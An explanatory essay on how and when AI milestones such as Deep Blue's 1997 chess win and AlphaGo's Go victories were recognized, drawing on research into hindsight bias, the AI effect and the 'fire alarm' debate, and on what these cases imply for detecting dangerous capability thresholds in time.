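# When AI milestones were recognized, and what that means for detecting dangerous capabilities in advance

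## What it means to recognize a milestone

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) have long measured its progress by milestones, which are levels of performance that someone named in advance, or picked out later, as significant. Examples include beating the world chess champion and passing for a human in conversation. More recently, AI companies and governments have named dangerous capabilities as milestones, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. For each milestone, one can ask whether people knew beforehand that AI would reach it, recognized it at the time, or realized it only afterwards.

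What counts as recognizing an AI milestone used to be a mostly historical question. It became practical when AI developers began to promise stronger protections for models that reach certain dangerous abilities, because those promises depend on someone noticing when a model has reached them. Chess, Go and the other famous cases are the nearest thing to a track record of noticing, but an imperfect one, since nobody had to act by a deadline when a computer won at chess.

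### Four dates

"When did AI pass the milestone?" can have four different answers, and people who disagree about it often have different ones in mind. Suppose that on 1 March a company finishes training a model that, with the right instructions, could diagnose a failing jet engine from a sound recording as well as a senior mechanic can. Nobody at the company tries this until 10 June, when an engineer does so out of curiosity and it works. The company announces the result on 1 September. Most mechanics attribute it to a lucky choice of recordings until several airlines run their own trials, and by 1 February the following year mechanics no longer dispute it.

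In this case, the *crossing date*, when a system could first do the thing, whether or not anyone knew, is 1 March. The *demonstration date*, when someone first saw a system do it in a test or in use, is 10 June. The *disclosure date*, when people outside the developer heard about it, is 1 September. The *acceptance date*, when most relevant experts agreed that it had happened, is the following 1 February. The *recognition lag* is the time from the crossing date to the acceptance date, which here is eleven months. For a little over three of those months nobody knew, for nearly three the company knew and kept quiet, and for five the experts argued. Better testing would have shortened only the first of these periods.

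The crossing date is hard to establish because nobody observes it. It can be no later than the first demonstration, but how much earlier it was is often a guess. An earlier failed test would not settle the question, since the testers might have given the model poor instructions. The date also depends on the standard, since the first model to get a diagnosis right once in ten tries may appear months before the first to get it right every time. Demonstration and disclosure can happen on the same afternoon, as in a public match between a program and a champion, with acceptance soon after. Sometimes people announce a milestone that no system has reached, which is a false alarm.

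### When somebody has to act

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability that a developer or government has said will trigger stronger safeguards. Developers publish their thresholds in a *safety framework*, a policy that lists the safeguards required at each one. The thresholds typically concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The safeguards might be tighter security against theft of the model, or filters on what it will help users do. The developer tests its models as they improve and uses the results to determine which safeguards it must apply.

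Little is lost if mechanics take eleven months to agree about jet engines. But safeguards against a dangerous ability have to be working before anyone can misuse it, so the deadline for detecting it is the date of release (or of any other exposure, such as theft) minus the time needed to prepare the safeguards. Suppose the model from the example will go on sale on 1 May and the safeguards take three months to build. The company would have to see the danger by 1 February, a month before the model has the ability. Even a perfect test on 1 March, with no recognition lag, would be too late unless the company is willing to postpone the release. Developers therefore try to set the warning level below the threshold, leaving a safety buffer.

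A threshold is easier to recognize than a milestone in another respect, because a developer that follows its own framework can act on a demonstration inside the company without waiting for the profession to agree. But the demonstration is harder to get. A match can show whether a program can beat the champion, but testers will not let a novice finish making a weapon to see whether a model can help. They use stand-ins for the real task instead, and people can always dispute what the results show. General acceptance matters again when people who never signed up to the framework, such as competitors or legislators, also have to act.

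### Why people miss it, or forget that they did

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to think it was more predictable than it was. People who believe they saw the last milestone coming have no reason to prepare better for the next. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff reported the founding experiments in 1975, and the journal *Quality and Safety in Health Care* later reprinted them as a classic, Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. He gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an episode they were unlikely to know, such as the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, along with four possible endings. One group wasn't told which ending was true. Four other groups read the same account with a final sentence that presented one of the endings as true, a different one for each group, so three of the four were given a false ending. All the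 students then estimated how probable each ending had been, based on the account.

Students who were not told how the conflict ended gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%, compared with 57.2% among those who had read that the British won. False reports had a similar effect. Students who believed the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome a probability of 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those told no ending. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, each with four reported endings, and in all 24 comparisons students gave an ending a higher probability when it was reported to have happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The reported ending also changed which facts students thought had mattered. Those who thought the British had won considered it important that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while those who thought the British had lost considered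 it unimportant.

Fischhoff then told a new class the endings and asked them to answer as if they had not known. The shift shrank only slightly, to 9.2 points. In a related study, people estimated the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. They later remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the outcomes they believed had happened. Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes the danger as "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future."

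Attempts to repeat these well-known experiments have had mixed results. A replication record, FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists three. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants and a fairly large effect, 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the "answer as if you did not know" experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no difference between judgments made with and without knowing the outcome; pooling every comparison gave an effect of only 0.12. A 2024 attempt by Pinto also failed, though both failures come from work on depressive symptoms and may not be independent. The size of the bias is therefore uncertain, at least for short texts about obscure events. Even so, there is little downside to relying on forecasts experts wrote beforehand, and distrusting their memories, when studying what they expected of a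 milestone.

The *AI effect* is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, described it in *Machines Who Think* and called it an "odd paradox", because other fields absorb AI's successes and AI researchers are left with whatever still fails. The roboticist Rodney Brooks attributed the change to understanding rather than success, remarking in 2002 that once people understand a system they call it "just computation".

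People may accept a program's win the same day, but only later, or never, accept that it means what they had once said it would. Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had expected that only a generally intelligent program would beat every human at chess. When a narrow program did it, he changed his view of chess.

There is a good defense of discounting a task once a machine has mastered it, even though this can look like moving the goalposts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, has pointed to a selection effect. People are unsure how much intelligence various tasks demand, so the impressive tasks that machines master first will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. A computer's victory at chess is then some evidence that computers are becoming intelligent, but stronger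 evidence that chess takes less intelligence than people thought. On this view the discounting is often correct, but when it is wrong, it feels the same to the people doing it. This problem should matter less for capability thresholds, at least in principle, because a model that helps somebody make a weapon is dangerous whether or not anybody calls it intelligent.

*Pluralistic ignorance* occurs while an event is still going on. Each person is unsure, sees that the others look calm and concludes that there is nothing to worry about, while the others do the same. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in questionnaires in a small room and then let smoke in through a vent. According to Lumen Learning's open textbook, 75% of the students who sat alone reported the smoke within four minutes, compared with 12% of the groups of three. Only three of the eight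 groups ever reported it, even though the smoke filled the room. When two of the three people were actors told to ignore the smoke, only 10% of the real subjects reported it.

The group figure is worse than it looks, because if three people each independently had a 75% chance of speaking up, at least one would do so in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³).

Later work found limits to this effect. A 2011 analysis by Fischer and colleagues, described in the same textbook, pooled over 105 studies with more than 7,500 participants. It found that people are less likely to help when others are present, but that the effect is weaker when the emergency is plainly dangerous and needs little interpretation. Skeptoid, a podcast about popular misconceptions, reports a study of video recordings of real public conflicts in which at least one bystander stepped in about 90% of the time, most often where the crowd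 was largest. A street fight is easy to recognize, whereas smoke from a vent might be steam. The effect therefore depends on how ambiguous the sign is, and a surprising test score from a new model is usually ambiguous in the way the smoke is.

### Will there be an alarm?

Yudkowsky based the best-known argument about recognizing advanced AI on the smoke experiment. His 2017 essay addressed people who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a human can, was too distant to prepare for, and who planned to start preparing when it got closer. He argued that they were waiting for a signal that would not come.

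Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm mainly creates *common knowledge* rather than informing people of a fire. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than a ringing alarm, which is usually a drill or a fault, yet people hesitate when they see smoke and leave when they hear the alarm. Once it rings, everyone knows there may be a fire and knows that the others know, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

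Yudkowsky next argues that even experts get no such signal when a technology is near. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi, by Yudkowsky's account, was 90% confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Not seeing how to do something feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two. The date depends on what the leading project knows, and almost everyone else has only average knowledge. Researchers also can't judge by how hard their work feels, because better tools move the frontier and work there is always hard.

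Yudkowsky also doubts that confident long forecasts rest on any model of progress. At a conference where eminent researchers had agreed that AGI was far away, he asked them for the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He cites a survey as well, in which researchers gave even odds of machines doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people within 44 years, but of all *occupations* being automatable only after 121. (The occupations group had first dated a series of particular jobs, which may have pushed their last answer later, so the gap is a little less damning than it looks.)

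People can dismiss any result short of AGI by saying the task turned out to be easier than they thought, and sometimes they will be right. Skeptics name tests that would convince them, such as seeing for themselves how to build an AGI or finding an AI truly smart in conversation, but they expect these tests to be met only at the very end of AGI development. So there will be no alarm before AGI arrives, and people who say they will act later will keep saying it.

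Yudkowsky had made a related claim in 2013, that after the striking event "they still won't believe you". He was responding to people who hope that event W will happen, that everyone will then see that X is true and endorse Y, and that they will therefore back the policy Z that the hopeful person favors. He expected each step to fail to follow from the one before. A few younger scientists would accept X, most of the public would not be able to tell W from the last press release, and politicians would cite W to support whatever they already favored. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the discussion that followed. As far as he knew, people had foreseen every large economic effect of a new technology years ahead, and he expected researchers and the elites who listen to them to see human-level AI coming as well.

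Yudkowsky's case is weak on history, because two chosen examples, Wright and Fermi, cannot show how often insiders are surprised, and he does not count the technologies that arrived about when their builders expected. His conclusion is also narrower than people sometimes take it to be. It concerns agreement that AGI is near, and does not imply that experts will fail to notice when a program wins at Go.

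Katja Grace, who had led the survey he cited, answered him in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She points out that people often ignore real fire alarms. In one experiment, participants kept filling in questionnaires while the alarm rang, often assuming that someone would come and lead them out if it mattered. If alarms do not reliably produce common knowledge, they must help in more modest ways. They give a cautious person something more objective to point to than a hunch, an excuse to leave without seeming afraid, or an authority to obey. Each of these comes in degrees, and AI risk already has some of them. For example, anyone can cite, without sounding like a crank, a survey in which researchers put the chance of extinction at 5%. Grace adds that other dangers became respectable to worry about without any single moment causing the change. She accepts that people react more slowly when they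 are being watched, and expects concern about AI to grow more slowly as a result, "but way more than none". She thinks the problem to work on is the way groups freeze, which she calls being "groupstruck".

Later events have partly supported both Yudkowsky and Grace. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, a short reference article, notes that AI has now met benchmarks that people once proposed as alarms, without most observers concluding that AGI was imminent. For example, the response was muted when a language model passed a version of the Turing test, as Yudkowsky would have predicted. But the same article records that the release of ChatGPT raised public awareness of AI, and that a marked increase in attention to safety followed. Attention shifted without an alarm, as Grace described, and it shifted more than the 2013 claim allowed for.

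For capability thresholds, the disagreement is mainly about speed. Opinion that shifts over several years is fast enough for a danger that grows over decades, but too slow for one that arrives between two versions of a model. A safety framework is meant to avoid this delay by having the company agree in advance which test results count as dangerous and what everyone will do if they appear, so that nobody has to see how others react before acting. This can remove the embarrassment of acting, but the results may be just as open to dispute, and a company that would rather not stop still has to interpret its own tests.

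## Chess: Deep Blue and Kasparov, 1997

On 11 May 1997, in New York, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won the last game of a six-game match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and took the match 3½ to 2½. People recognized the milestone the same day. *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ* (Weber, 1997), in the next morning's *New York Times*, reported that Deep Blue had "unseated humanity, at least temporarily".

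"At least temporarily" was a sensible reservation, because beating the champion in a match is a different milestone from being stronger than every human player. The match victory has an exact date, but machines probably became stronger than every human player some time between 2002 and 2006, and no single event marked the change.

### Measuring strength at chess

Chess players have an unusually good measure of ability, the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If player A has rating *R*<sub>A</sub> and player B has rating *R*<sub>B</sub>, then A's expected score per game, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, is

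*E*<sub>A</sub> = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

*Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (Milvang, 2024) gives the formula in this form. The expected score depends only on the difference between the players' ratings. Equally rated players expect half a point each, and a player rated 200 points higher than the opponent expects about 0.76. Players gain rating points when they score more than the formula predicts and lose them when they score less. A beginner has a rating of around 800, an average tournament player 1500, a master 2200 and a grandmaster at least 2500. Kasparov's highest rating was 2851.

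In 2006 the Swedish Chess Computer Association rated a program called Rybka at 2902, 51 points above Kasparov's peak. Under the Elo formula, that lead gives Rybka an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−51/400)), or about 0.57 per game, so it should have scored about 57 points in a hundred games against Kasparov at his best. Based on this rating comparison, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates superhuman chess to 2006.

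### The climb from beginner to grandmaster

The same analysis starts in 1957, when the first complete chess program appeared and played at roughly beginner level (the rating of 800 comes from a chart whose sources nobody has found). Progress from beginner to superhuman play therefore took 49 years. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, expected much faster progress. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* reproduces their forecast that a computer would be world champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition".

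A chess program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on to some depth. It scores each final position on things like the pieces left and the safety of the king, then works backward, assuming each side will choose its best move. Each further half-move of depth, called a *ply*, multiplies the number of positions by about 38. Alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines that cannot affect the choice, cuts that factor to about six. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) reports that programmers in the 1970s found that each extra ply added about 200 rating points. After that, much of the work went into getting faster computers.

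Chess programs reached the level of an average tournament player in 1966, passed a rating of 2000 in 1979 and passed 2200 in 1983. When asked in January 1988 whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before the year 2000, Kasparov said, "No way." Ten months later Deep Thought, built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament. Kasparov easily beat Deep Thought in two games in 1989, by which time IBM was hiring its designers to build a successor.

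### The matches of 1996 and 1997

The successor, Deep Blue, first played Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996 and won the opening game, the first time a world champion had lost to a computer under tournament conditions. Kasparov studied its weaknesses, won three of the other five games and drew two. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports a consensus that his dominance would only have grown if the match had continued. Most experts expected him to score at least four points out of six in the rematch, equivalent to an advantage of about 120 Elo rating points.

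Outsiders knew little about the new machine. IBM had remade its chess chips, doubling its speed to about 200 million positions per second, and had hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin to improve its chess knowledge. Kasparov prepared for the kind of program he knew, planning to play slowly and wait for positional mistakes. The plan worked in the first game. In the second, Deep Blue spent about fifteen minutes, five times its usual allowance, on a quiet bishop move that Kasparov thought only the world's best players could find. He resigned that game, and analysts on the internet soon discovered that he could have forced a draw. He suggested that humans had helped the machine. Schaeffer and Plaat saw no evidence of this and thought the long search explained the move. Three draws followed. In the sixth game, Kasparov made a well-known error on his seventh move and resigned after nineteen moves.

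Schaeffer and Plaat had no doubt that Deep Blue's win was a milestone and said that most of their field had not expected it yet. But they asked whether Deep Blue was now better than the best human and answered "No, at least not yet." They thought Kasparov had played the better chess and wasted his chances, and pointed out that Deep Blue had not faced any other top grandmaster. Keene (1997), a grandmaster, likewise argued in *How Kasparov lost* that Kasparov had defeated himself. Chabris, a chess editor, thought the match showed that Deep Blue was one of the greatest players of all time.

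### How much six games can prove

If Deep Blue and Kasparov had been equally strong, Deep Blue would still have had about a 39% chance of winning their six-game match, assuming each player wins a quarter of the games and half are drawn. Under that assumption, each game is like tossing two fair coins and giving a player half a point for every head, so a player wins the match with at least seven heads in twelve tosses. Another 23% of such matches would be tied. Even a player rated 100 points lower would win about one match in ten. The result therefore made it unlikely that Deep Blue was much weaker than Kasparov, but it could not show that Deep Blue was stronger.

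Judging the moves instead of the results is one way around the shortage of games. In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, the computer scientist Regan compared the moves in the main human–computer matches with the choices of a later, stronger engine (a chess-playing program) and converted each player's accuracy into a rating. Deep Blue rated 2850, plus or minus 190, in the 1997 match, and Kasparov 2585, plus or minus 260. In 1996 Deep Blue rated 2915 and Kasparov 2610, with similar margins. By this measure Deep Blue was slightly more accurate in 1996, when it lost, though nearly everyone who watched both matches thought it had improved a great deal by 1997. Regan cautions that the method measures similarity to the later engine and ignores how hard a player makes things for the opponent. With margins this wide, it can't settle who was stronger in 1997 either.

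More games would have helped. Kasparov challenged IBM to a ten-game match that autumn, but according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, IBM declined and retired the machine.

The missing evidence came from matches with other programs, most of them running on far more ordinary hardware. Newborn (2011) covers these matches in *Beyond Deep Blue*. Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior in 2003. The best humans were still drawing with machines six years after Deep Blue's win, which is odd if machines surpassed them in 1997. In 2005 the machine Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the leading grandmasters, by 5½ to ½. Regan's ratings for that match are 3160 for Hydra and 2825 for Adams, a gap well outside the margins of error. Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2 in 2006. By 2010 Newborn could write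 that there was "little question" that the best engines were stronger than the best humans.

These matches matter because the 2006 ratings are weaker evidence than they look. The Swedish association's figures come mainly from games between computers, which, as Regan notes, do not connect with the human rating scale, so a rating of 2902 on one list and 2851 on the other might not mean a 51-point difference in strength. But the matches point to about the same year, so machines had probably overtaken every human player by about 2006. Acceptance came within about four years of that date, perhaps sooner.

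### What the forecasters expected

In 1968 the International Master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet in 1978. As late as 1984, a panel of experts could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*.

Levy later made two forecasts that allow an unusually direct comparison between a trend line and a judgment. In 1986 he plotted the ratings of the best programs from 1967 to 1985 and extended the line, which reached world-champion level in 1994. In 1989 he asked 43 computer scientists and strong players at the computer chess championship in Edmonton when a program would be able to defeat the champion. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), an internet newsgroup discussion, gives the results from a book by Levy and Newborn. The median answer was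 about 2000 and the mean was 2005, excluding anyone who did not name a year. At least one person said "never". Levy's own answer was 2014, twenty years later than his trend line predicted.

Measured against the 1997 match, the trend line was three years early and the median expert was about three years late, so neither did better. Levy's personal judgment was seventeen years late. But the people in the newsgroup disagreed about what the question had meant. Whitley took it to mean a computer "demonstrably SUPERIOR" to the champion, while Robert Hyatt, a chess programmer who had answered the poll, remembered it as asking about a match for the title. If the forecasts are instead measured against the year machines became stronger than every human player, the experts did better, because their average of 2005 was almost exact and the trend line was about twelve years early.

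Close knowledge of the problem did not reliably make predictions more accurate. Hyatt had predicted 2000 in the poll, but by 1993 he had moved his forecast to between 2010 and 2020, because he had spent two years failing to get his program to judge, as he usually could, whether a lone advanced pawn was a strength or a liability. The obstacle was real, but a machine could win without solving it in general. Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief designer, made the opposite mistake. He predicted 1994 in the poll, and in 1990 his team wrote that their next machine might prevail "perhaps as soon as 1992". The builders of a technology can therefore be too hopeful about it, as well as too pessimistic, as Wilbur Wright was in Yudkowsky's example.

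In 1990 the team planned a machine a thousand times faster than Deep Thought and predicted its rating from that increase in speed. If each extra ply requires searching six times as many positions, a thousandfold speedup adds nearly four plies, or about 800 rating points at 200 points per ply. Added to Deep Thought's level of about 2600, that gave a rating of 3400, some 500 points above their figure for Kasparov's record. That same year, a rival group at Carnegie Mellon led by Hans Berliner ran experiments in which programs played themselves, and concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion "in any foreseeable time".

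Regan judges that the outcome fell between the two, which seems right. Deep Blue in 1997 was about 270 times as fast as Deep Thought, and the team's rule would have given it a rating of about 3200, far above what anyone credits it with. The rule was already doubtful when the team used it, because tests on an earlier machine, Belle, had shown that the gain per ply shrank at greater depths. Berliner's group was right that knowledge mattered. Doubling the speed between the two Kasparov matches added less than half a ply, so Simon and a co-author attributed most of the improvement to better chess knowledge (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997, *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*). But that knowledge proved easier to add than Berliner's conclusion suggested.

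After the match, Levy (1997), in *The Meta-Science of Prediction in Computer Chess*, reviewed over two decades of predictions to see who had been nearly right. He compared them with two extrapolations, one based on positions examined per second and the other on the yearly gain in playing strength, and used them to help judge whether Deep Blue was now stronger than Kasparov. He concluded that it was among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand. This was quite a concession from someone who had expected to wait until 2014, though he did not rank the machine first.

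The roboticist Moravec published a curve of computer chess ratings in *Power and Presence* (1998) that rises steadily from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, or about 46 points a year. He drew this version after the match, so it doesn't show that the result was easy to predict. He also labeled 2700 "world champion", although Kasparov's rating before the match was 2820, so the curve assumes the match result. Regan also notes that a related chart by Moravec puts Deep Blue well below the line through the earlier machines. A trend drawn after the event is prone to hindsight bias, so Levy's 1986 line, which he committed to eleven years before the match, is better evidence for extrapolation.

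Some people had taken the trends in machine chess seriously beforehand. McCarthy (1989), in *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, thought it plausible that known techniques and faster hardware would beat the champion within ten years, which they did. The day before the last game in 1997, the computer scientist Traub (1997), in *Deep Blue*, remarked that the improvement in machine chess had pointed to a computer champion by the late 1990s. People who judged by the latest match were surprised. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the Yale AI researcher Drew McDermott (1997) admitted he had been wrong to tell his students, after Kasparov's 1996 victory, that computers would need many years to challenge the best humans. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan expected Kasparov to win the 1997 match easily and was "stunned" when he lost that match, though in the same essay he called an eventual human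 defeat inevitable, whether in 1997 or 2007.

The trend lines were more accurate than the worst judgments. They were good enough to show that the champion was at risk of losing to a computer in the 1990s, but not precise enough to show which match Kasparov should worry about. It is harder to say whether such trend lines can give useful warning of other abilities, because chess had thirty years of ratings on a single scale and few abilities have a comparable record.

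### Was it thinking?

People began to revise what a chess victory would mean before Deep Blue had won a match. A *New York Times* report on the 1996 contest, published in The Spokesman-Review as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, quotes Douglas Hofstadter: "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he had treated chess as a creative activity as open-ended as music or literature. After a decade of progress by computers, he had come to think a program could bypass deep thinking "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". He still thought music and literature needed a soul, and said he would find it terrible if a computer produced them at an artistic level.

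The philosopher John Searle went further and called chess a trivial game, because both players can see everything and every position has a best move. He said that building a machine to find that move was no more important than building a pocket calculator. Simon disagreed. He said that Deep Blue was thinking because it could recognize useless possibilities and drop them, rather than examine every one. He admitted that his 1957 forecast had been wrong and that he had not foreseen how much brute calculation would contribute.

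A popular form of the objection was that searching through positions is not intelligence. A 1997 column in the Washington Examiner described the machine's calculation and concluded, "This is not artificial intelligence", reserving the term for programs that imitate human thought. Kasparov himself had sensed something like intelligence in his opponent, so the people most confident that it had none were not always those closest to the games.

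In his reply, McDermott agreed that Deep Blue was not intelligent, but thought most people had the wrong reason for saying so. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence must break it into smaller steps that are not themselves intelligent. Individual neurons are as unintelligent as chess chips, and the steps of a truly intelligent computer would look just as mechanical as Deep Blue's. The mechanical nature of the search therefore cannot show that intelligence is missing.

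He also questioned how anyone knows that grandmasters do not search. They are not aware of examining millions of positions, but people are unaware of most of what their brains do. A grandmaster's skill might come from comparing the position with 10,000 others studied before, he suggested, and we call it insight when the right one comes to mind but drudgery when a computer checks all 10,000. McDermott used Hofstadter's image of flight to argue the opposite conclusion. An airplane's wings stay still and nobody denies that it flies, so in his view the machine's different method was no reason to deny that it thinks about chess.

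The two men disagreed more about the word "thinking" than about the machine. McDermott considered Deep Blue narrow because it could not recognize a chess piece, pick one up, or talk about the game it had just won. He concluded that it was "a little bit" intelligent.

The people who discounted the victory were right on that point, and some of them had made it in advance, so they were not changing their standards after the fact. McCarthy, who predicted in 1989 that a program would beat the champion, complained in the same paper that competition and commerce had crowded out the science. The best results were coming from faster hardware and attention to chess-specific detail, and he wanted tournaments that rewarded programs for finding the answer with the least search. At a conference session described in *IJCAI 1991 Panel* (1991), the researcher David Wilkins argued that the board game Go was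 a better subject for AI and proposed a tournament that would stop people from tailoring a program's evaluation by hand.

Little of Deep Blue's computing power could be used for anything but chess. Moravec estimated that its special chips chose moves as fast as a general-purpose computer running three trillion instructions per second could have, while the part of the machine that could run other programs managed about a billion. People had spent years developing much of its chess judgment by hand. Simon and his co-author Toshinori Munakata admired the result, but concluded that human programming could not supply the knowledge needed for harder problems and that machines would have to learn it for themselves. AlphaGo, the program that eventually beat the best Go players, learned in this way.

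## Go: AlphaGo, 2015–2017

For almost twenty years after Deep Blue, computers could not beat professional Go players without a handicap. DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, built AlphaGo, which beat a professional in October 2015 and the world's top-ranked player in May 2017. People argued far less about what these wins proved than they had about chess. Recognition was still delayed, because almost nobody outside DeepMind knew about the first win for about three and a half months.

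### Why Go was hard

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. They capture stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The first player has 361 possible moves, and a typical position has about 250, compared with 35 in chess, according to Big Think. Looking ahead two moves by each player therefore means examining about four billion positions in Go and about 1.5 million in chess.

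Go positions are also hard to score. A chess program can roughly estimate who is ahead by counting pieces. In Go all the stones are alike, and a large group may be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on whether the opponent can capture it dozens of moves later. Without a usable score, programs gained little from faster computers. The computer-go.info history *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* describes a period from about 2000 to 2006 when extra processing power hardly helped.

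Go programs began improving again in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search. To judge a position, the program plays many quick, partly random games from there to the end and counts how often each side wins. It spends more of these trial games on the moves that have done well so far. Adding processors now allowed more trial games, which made the programs stronger. In July 2014, *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) still presented randomness as the way computers might finally master the game. Late that year, programmers began trying deep neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, and found them very effective.

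*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind combined the search with two kinds of network, called policy networks and value networks. A policy network gives each possible move in a position a probability, so the search can follow a few promising moves and ignore the rest. DeepMind trained it on human games from the online Go server KGS, then improved it by having the program play itself. A value network estimates who will win from a given position. This supplied the score that Go programs had lacked, so the search did not have to run to the end of the game.

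AlphaGo was less of a general-purpose learner than its publicity suggested. Brundage (2016) pointed out in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that the program contained some hand-crafted Go features, and that a team of 15 to 20 people, some of them experts in computer Go, had designed the networks and training with Go in mind.

### From a private match to a public one

In October 2015 Fan Hui, the European champion, played five formal games against AlphaGo behind closed doors and lost them all. He won two of five informal games played with less time per move, which press reports often left out. DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016, when *Nature* published the paper.

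In the meantime, DeepMind, Fan Hui and the people handling the paper at the journal knew about the result. Their silence was probably routine, since journals take months to review a paper and expect researchers to hold the news until publication. It harmed no one. But anyone else trying to predict that winter when a computer would beat a professional on even terms was forecasting something that had already happened.

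The public evidence suggested a lower level of play. Amateur Go ranks run from 30 kyu, for a beginner, up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 7 dan. Professionals have a separate dan scale above that. Facebook's program darkforest had reached a solid amateur 5 dan on KGS, and an experimental version of another program, Zen, briefly reached 7 dan in January. Companies have since been the first to know about abilities with more serious consequences than winning at Go.

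From the announcement, people learned only how strong AlphaGo had been in October. DeepMind kept improving the program, and only DeepMind could play the new version against the old one. Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the most successful players in the game's history, had agreed to a March match against AlphaGo. According to AFP's *Game over?* (2016), he said he had heard that the program was "surprisingly strong and getting stronger", but was confident of winning "at least this time". AlphaGo beat him 4–1, losing the fourth game.

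Even people watching every move found it hard to tell how strong the program was. Commentary that the Future of Life Institute published during the match gave two reasons. Professionals did not understand the purpose of many of AlphaGo's moves, and the program maximized its chance of winning rather than its margin, so a close score did not show that Lee had nearly won. After three games, observers could not rule out that AlphaGo would have won even if Lee had started a stone ahead.

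Around the turn of 2017, AlphaGo played strong professionals online under an anonymous account and won 60 games in a row before DeepMind revealed its identity. In May it won all three games against Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. DeepMind then retired it, calling the event the "highest possible pinnacle" for the program. Kierulf (2017), in *Highest Possible Pinnacle?*, called this reason "rubbish" because nobody yet knew whether AlphaGo could beat the best players after giving them a head start. IBM had likewise retired Deep Blue before anyone could measure it properly.

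The anonymous games were better evidence of AlphaGo's lead than either famous match. If two players are equally strong, each has about a 19% chance of winning at least four games out of five, and a 12.5% chance of winning three out of three. But even a player who wins 95% of games has less than a 5% chance of winning 60 in a row. Online games are quick, which suits a computer, so the results may overstate AlphaGo's lead in slower play, but they leave little doubt that it was ahead.

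Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, uses a different argument to date superhuman play to 2017. In October of that year, DeepMind announced a new version of AlphaGo that had won 89 of 100 games against the version that played Ke Jie in May. Grace reasons that if the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the new version would have won more than half. By her account, programs had taken more than 30 years to progress from beginner to superhuman play. The date when AlphaGo became able to beat Lee Sedol is less certain, but it probably fell between October 2015 and March 2016, while DeepMind was improving the program in private.

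### What people had expected

After the Fan Hui result, people at DeepMind and elsewhere remarked that experts had thought such a result was a decade or more away. One of those experts was Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, then among the best Go programs. In 2014 a reporter for *Wired* asked him when a machine would beat a professional without a head start. "I think maybe ten years," he said, adding that he did not like to make predictions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave about the same figure that year in his book *Superintelligence*, reasoning that programs were gaining roughly one dan a year.

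Other forecasts were much closer. In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's designer, also guessed about ten years, which was right. The *Wired* reporter cited his forecast in 2014 as a reason to be wary of such predictions. Brundage reports that in 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in program strength and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which was one year too soon. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved one form of poker, predicted that it would take five years at most. At about the same time, specialists at a game-AI gathering generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress.

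Nobody had surveyed the experts systematically, so the record does not show that they were surprised as a group. Brundage chose his examples after the Fan Hui result to argue that the surprise had been exaggerated, and the people who repeated Coulom's remark also selected their evidence.

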